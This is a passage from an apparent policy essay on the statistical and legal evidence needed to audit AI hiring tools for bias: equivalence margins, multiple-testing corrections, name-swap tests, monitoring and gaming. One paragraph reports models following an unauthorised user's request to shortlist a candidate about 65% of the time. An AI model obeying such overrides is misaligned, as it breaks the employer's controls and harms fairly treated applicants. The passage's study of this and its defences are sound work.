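The file should also specify the formula in advance, because changing it can reverse a verdict. Huang and Hooker tested whether 34 Illinois car insurers used other information as a stand-in for the racial make-up of a postal district. The standard formula flagged none, but it treats the test's two calculations as independent even though both use the same prices. The corrected formula found a statistically significant effect at all 34, and at 16 the effect also exceeded the researchers' threshold for size. The data covered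 one driver profile and whole districts, so the result illustrates the method but doesn't settle whether any insurer discriminated. An auditor who compares the CV scores of men and women with the same experience could also wrongly treat related calculations as independent.

### Who sets the margin

With a margin of 0.80, the retailer in the second row of the table passes, even though 100 more of the 2,000 women would have got interviews at the men's rate. Federal policy may not keep that margin. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review.

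Standards bodies are unlikely to set a margin soon. The draft European standard on managing bias relies partly on the company to state which biases are unwanted. In the US, a presentation by NIST (2026) lists a plan to remove references to diversity and equity from its main framework for managing AI risk. A legislature or regulator will probably have to choose the margin, and should do so before anyone sees the results.

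The margin for name swaps should be much tighter than the one for selection rates, because an employer may have a good reason to prefer experience that more men have, but not to prefer a man's name. One percentage point would be a defensible starting figure. If 2% of decisions change at random when the name changes, half in each direction, the test would need about 1,700 pairs of CVs to give a model that favours neither sex an 80% chance of passing. For a more erratic model, with 10% of decisions changing at random, it would need about 8,600 pairs.

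### Many jobs and many groups

If the retailer's auditor makes five comparisons for each of the six jobs (one by sex, one by age and one for each of three racial or ethnic groups), there will be 30 tests. Even if the tool were perfectly fair, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 79% at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the tests are independent.

The strictest common correction divides 5% by 30 and flags only results with a p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large by chance) below 0.0017. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the flagged results on average. The auditor lists the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a limit of 0.05 × 1/30, the second with 0.05 × 2/30, and so on, then flags the last one below its limit and every result before it. If the four smallest values are 0.001,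 0.003, 0.004 and 0.02, and the rest are larger than their limits, this method flags the first three results, while the stricter one flags only the first.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) combines the Benjamini–Hochberg method with a test of whether each group's gap exceeds a tolerance. Its guarantee covers groups that don't overlap, such as Black women and white women. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) provides methods for larger collections of groups, including every combination of several traits.

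A correction protects the employer from false accusations, but it can also help an employer hide a real disparity. If the retailer added 70 pointless comparisons to its 30, the strictest limit would fall from 0.0017 to 0.0005, and a real disparity could fail to meet it. The plan should therefore name the comparisons in advance.

Equivalence tests, by contrast, need no correction for multiple testing if the law requires the retailer to pass for every job and group, because a tool with even one unacceptable gap can pass overall only if it passes the test for that gap. But a fair employer with an 80% chance of passing each of 30 independent tests would have almost no chance of passing them all. To have an 80% chance overall, it would need a chance of more than 99% on each test, which would require much larger samples. A regulator could avoid this by judging each job separately, so that a shortage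 of accounting applicants doesn't stop the retailer from passing for its warehouse jobs.

### Showing that the test can find bias

The file should contain evidence that the method detects a disparity when one exists. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this by planting gaps of known size in their data, and the retailer's auditor could do the same with the warehouse log. The auditor would first shuffle the labels for men and women at random, which removes any real gap. Next, the auditor would change one in five of the selected "women" to rejections, lowering their selection rate from 50% to 40%. With 385 people per group, the analysis should flag the planted gap in about 80% of trials and raise a false alarm in about 5% of trials where the auditor planted nothing.

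That exercise checks only the statistics. To check the name-swap test as well, the vendor could prepare a second version of the tool with a hidden instruction to deduct points from women's CVs. The auditor would test both versions without knowing which was which.

The auditor also needs to know how often a model's decisions change after trivial edits to the wording. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 models on invented cases in ten fields, including hiring. In 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a harmless synonym, about 5% of decisions changed, and the researchers used this rate as the baseline. Changing a demographic detail reversed 2.2% of decisions on average, and every field's rate was below the baseline.

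The statistical power that Basu and Chakraborty report is less reassuring than it looks. They state that 50 pairs per area would give them 80% power to detect a rate of 10%, but an exact calculation for their test gives about 38%. Power would approach 80% only if the rate were about 15%. Their main results also used only ten cases per model in each area. An evidence file should include the power calculation so that others can check it.

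### Question formats and relevant qualifications

A tool that picked interviewees by lottery would pass every test described so far, so the file also has to show that the model responds to qualifications. Roy and colleagues provide the most detailed published test of this. They wrote CVs for 14 jobs in India, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones, which made 210 CVs. Fifteen experts in the relevant fields reviewed them. Four models then judged the CVs in six formats: a yes-or-no decision, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two CVs, and a ranking of four.

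The answer format strongly affected how sensitive the models were to changes in a CV, and scores from 0 to 100 were the most sensitive. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 after three required qualifications were removed from the CV, but it still shortlisted that CV every time when it could answer only yes or no. In the checklist format, the models' rates of noticing a missing requirement ranged from 26% to 87%. When comparing two CVs, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second.

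The same score also meant different things depending on the model. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for two of the others. If the retailer changed models and kept its cut-off at 70, who gets an interview could change even if both models ranked the applicants identically.

Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of surnames associated with India's protected castes. They didn't run an equivalence test, so this is weaker evidence than passing one would be. Individual scores sometimes differed a lot. For example, GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened IT CV 55 points under one surname and 78 under another, although other pairs differed in the opposite direction.

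Their criteria also cover who can change a decision. In one test, the models followed an unauthorised user's request to waive a requirement and shortlist a candidate about 65% of the time. Setting clear permission rules and marking the user's text as separate from the system's instructions cut this to about 1%. This matters for fairness because managers who could get their friends shortlisted this way would change the selection rates even if the model stayed the same.

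The retailer should fully test the format it uses and run a smaller test of any other that recruiters could switch to, but it doesn't need to use all six formats. The criteria contain no numerical pass marks. The study used invented CVs and didn't check whether high scorers did well at work, so an employer would need its own evidence of that.

### The version record and new tests

Anyone who relies on the result later has to know what the auditor tested. Huang and Hooker want the auditor to send all the requests within a short period, in case the company updates its model halfway through. The auditor should record the time and model version for each result, and keep the complete data with a hash of the files so that any later alteration can be detected. For a language model, the record also needs the full prompt, the settings and the cut-off.

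Roy and colleagues say a change to the model, prompt, answer format, screening rules or permissions can undermine an earlier decision to deploy. The retailer would not have to repeat everything after each change.

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The provider changes or replaces the model | Name swaps, response to qualifications, and selection rates on stored CVs, for every job |
| The employer changes the prompt or answer format | The same tests, for the jobs affected |
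| The employer changes the cut-off | Selection rates from stored scores, and name swaps at the new cut-off |
| The employer uses the tool for a new job | Everything, for that job |
| Different kinds of people start to apply | Selection rates |
| A monitored ratio crosses its warning level | Selection rates, followed by a search for the cause |

### Data from live use

Tests before release can't show what recruiters will do with the scores. The retailer should therefore log the score, the cut-off, the model version, any change a recruiter made and the final decision for every application. It should store applicants' answers about race, sex and age separately, where recruiters can't see them.

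*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* adds a check on individual decisions. It scores each real application twice, once as submitted and once with the signs of protected traits set to a common baseline. On census data, a reviewer who looked at the 5% of decisions with the most suspicious changes would have found 55% of the people whose rejection the second score reversed, compared with 6% for a reviewer who chose cases by group membership. The paper didn't test language models. Using the method on them would require rewriting the CV and repeating the scoring to allow for random variation. Because the method defines harm by its own second score, the 55% measures how well it ranks cases for review, not how much discrimination it finds.

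Repeated checks need a limit on their overall chance of a false alarm. The simplest approach is to divide a permitted 5% among four quarterly checks, at 1.25% each. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops a method that lets auditors who can see only a limited number of outputs test against a tolerance as results arrive.

Official guidance is most limited here. NIST (2026) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release and reported repeated calls for more guidance, including on field studies and incident monitoring. In August, NIST (2026) announced a framework for assessing an AI system's real-world effects, with tests adapted to each application. This framework is closer to what an employer needs than a general benchmark is, but it isn't a hiring standard.

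### Small employers and small groups

A shop that gets 60 applicants a year for one job, half of them women, would need almost 13 years to reach the 770 people in the warehouse example. It has several better options than publishing a ratio based on one year's 30 women.

Besides running name swaps, the shop can change how the tool makes decisions. Basu and Chakraborty had models extract facts from each case and then applied a fixed rule to decide. In hiring, no decisions changed when they varied the name, added a prestigious credential or changed the phrasing, and the 95% interval for the share that changed had an upper limit of 1.1%. An owner can also read a fixed rule and check whether each item is relevant to the job. However, the method made one model, GPT-5.2, less consistent across the ten fields, and a rule that penalises career breaks would still exclude more women.

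Several shops that use the same configuration of the tool for the same kind of job could combine their data. The auditor should compare men and women within each shop and then average the gaps, because pooling the raw data can distort the comparison. The average can still hide one bad shop among several good ones, so it should be used to support a claim about the tool, not about each shop.

For small groups, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a starting assumption and reports a range of plausible values. If a shop selects 9 of 20 Black women and the auditor starts by assuming every selection rate is equally likely, the 95% range runs from about 26% to 66%. The range shows how imprecise the observed 45% is, though the method can't add information that the sample lacks.

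### Where a fairness certificate fits

A statistical certificate based on Clopper–Pearson bounds could serve as the name-swap evidence in the file, if someone other than the provider chose the names and CVs. The file would still need to show which way the results changed when the names were swapped, and how those changes compare with the differences between two runs of identical CVs. A cryptographic proof could strengthen the version record by showing that the model in use is the one that passed.

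The selection rates would need a separate certificate, which would cover only one pool of applicants, one cut-off and one period. No certificate can show that the retailer's log is complete, that recruiters follow the scores or that the scores predict good work.

### Matching the evidence to the legal effect

Tang and colleagues distinguish two uses of an audit. A regulator that wants to declare a violation should avoid false accusations, while one looking for early signs of trouble should worry more about missing real problems and can accept more false alarms.

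When an audit declares a violation, Tang and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the gap. They call this bound a certificate, but it certifies a violation and can't be used to certify fairness. Suppose the law tolerates a gap of 5 points and the auditor finds rates of 50% and 40% among 385 men and 385 women. A standard approximation puts the lower bound, at 95% confidence, at about 4.1 points. The auditor has shown that there is a gap but not that it exceeds the tolerance, which would justify an investigation but not a fine for exceeding the limit.

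An employer that wants a legal benefit should have to prove that the gap is within the margin. The benefit should depend on how much harm a mistaken pass could do.

| Legal effect | Evidence that should suffice |
|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Numbers, selection rates and confidence ranges for each job, with missing data and the version tested; no minimum sample or pass mark |
| Permission to deploy | Equivalence on name swaps, a test of response to qualifications, a trial on past applicants' CVs, and a dated plan for testing live results |
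| Rebuttable presumption in the employer's favour | Equivalence on live selection rates and on name swaps for the job in dispute, with an outsider's check that the data are complete |
| Safe harbour | All of the above, with evidence that the scores predict job performance and that the employer looked for a less harmful version |

Disclosure requires the least evidence because readers can judge an imprecise figure if they can see its range. The accounting job's ratio would belong in a public report, marked as insufficient information.

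Permission to deploy has to rest on weaker evidence than a presumption does, because live results don't exist yet, so it should be provisional. The retailer could start using the tool for warehouse jobs if it agrees to run an equivalence test after 1,000 men and 1,000 women have applied. For accounting jobs, where that test would take decades, the regulator could require regular reviews of individual decisions instead.

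A presumption in the employer's favor should cover only the job, groups, period and version in the file. A rejected applicant could rebut it by showing, for example, that the log left people out. If the employer had too little information, neither side would get a presumption, and the ordinary rules of evidence would apply.

A safe harbour is the hardest to justify. The retailer that passed in the earlier table still interviewed 100 fewer women than it would have at the men's rate, and some of them may have been rejected because of a requirement unrelated to the job. Evidence on job performance and alternatives is relevant to that question, but applicants should be able to challenge it in court. This file would at most justify protection from regulatory penalties, with applicants' own claims left intact.

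### Cost and gaming

Few employers may be able to afford all this. Most of the expense is in collecting reliable data on applicants and paying someone to check it. At one cent a request, the 3,400 requests needed for 1,700 name-swap pairs would cost only $34 for each job. The international guidance accepts that evaluators must trade statistical power against their budget, and says it is still an open question whether cheaper versions of tests count as good practice.

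Much of the cost needn't fall on each employer. A vendor could run the name swaps and qualification tests once for all customers that use the same configuration, and each employer would then add its own selection rates. The law could also base the evidence it requires on the legal benefit an employer seeks. A small shop that only has to disclose its results needs a few pages, while a national retailer that wants a legal presumption in its favor can pay for an audit.

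Gaming is a more serious problem. If the regulator published its list of names and CVs, a developer could train the model on them. The international guidance suggests keeping test questions or answers private. In July 2026, NIST began an evaluation programme that uses data hidden from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A regulator could publish its rules for drawing names and CVs, so that everyone knows what a pass means, but draw a new secret sample for each audit.

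A fixed margin might also encourage employers to aim for a ratio just inside it. An equivalence test makes this difficult because the whole confidence interval must fall within the margin. If the warehouse job's true ratio were 0.81, the retailer would need almost 99,000 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of passing, so it would do better to find the cause of the gap.

The retailer might instead interview a few more women just to change the ratio, as opponents of outcome testing fear. The test can't prevent that by itself, but the log of recruiters' changes would expose it. An employer that lost the presumption could still defend its selection procedure as job related, so the retailer would have a legal alternative to balancing its results, which a mandatory pass mark would not provide.
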